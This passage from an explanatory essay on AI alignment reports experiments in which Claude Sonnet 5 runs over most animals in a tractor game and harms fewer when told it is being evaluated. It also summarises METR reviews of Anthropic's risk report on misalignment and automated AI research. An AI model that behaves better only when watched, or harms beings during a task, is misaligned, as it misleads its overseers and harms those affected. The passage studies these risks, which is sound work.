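A stated aim is weaker evidence than conduct. Claude Sonnet 5 came out after the constitution gained its passage on animals, yet in the tractor game without the moral briefing, it ran over 99% of the animals. Reasoning was turned off in that run, but an instruction that works only when the model reasons about it falls short of the ants' hope of making people love them. Faunalytics similarly criticizes rules for teaching a model to follow instructions about animals without teaching it why their welfare matters.

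Models may also behave better when they know they are being evaluated. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 19% of the animals during its shift on the tractor, but only 10% when told that the shift was an evaluation. Claude Haiku 4.5's behaviour hardly changed. A search through 3,120 transcripts of the travel test found no sign that any model had recognised it as a test, but a model may not write down everything that affects its choice.

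### Why the risk is low for now

Good behaviour in a test is also limited evidence of what an AI would do if nobody could stop it, and none of these experiments gave a model that much power. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because training or safeguards had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

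In the analogy's terms, people are safe for now mainly because they can still stop the dam. The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

Protection that depends on limited capabilities lasts only as long as the limits do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, considered whether AI might speed up AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An AI that speeds up AI research would help remove the limits METR was relying on, and could do so before anyone had found out how much weight such a system gives to people when no briefing mentions them.
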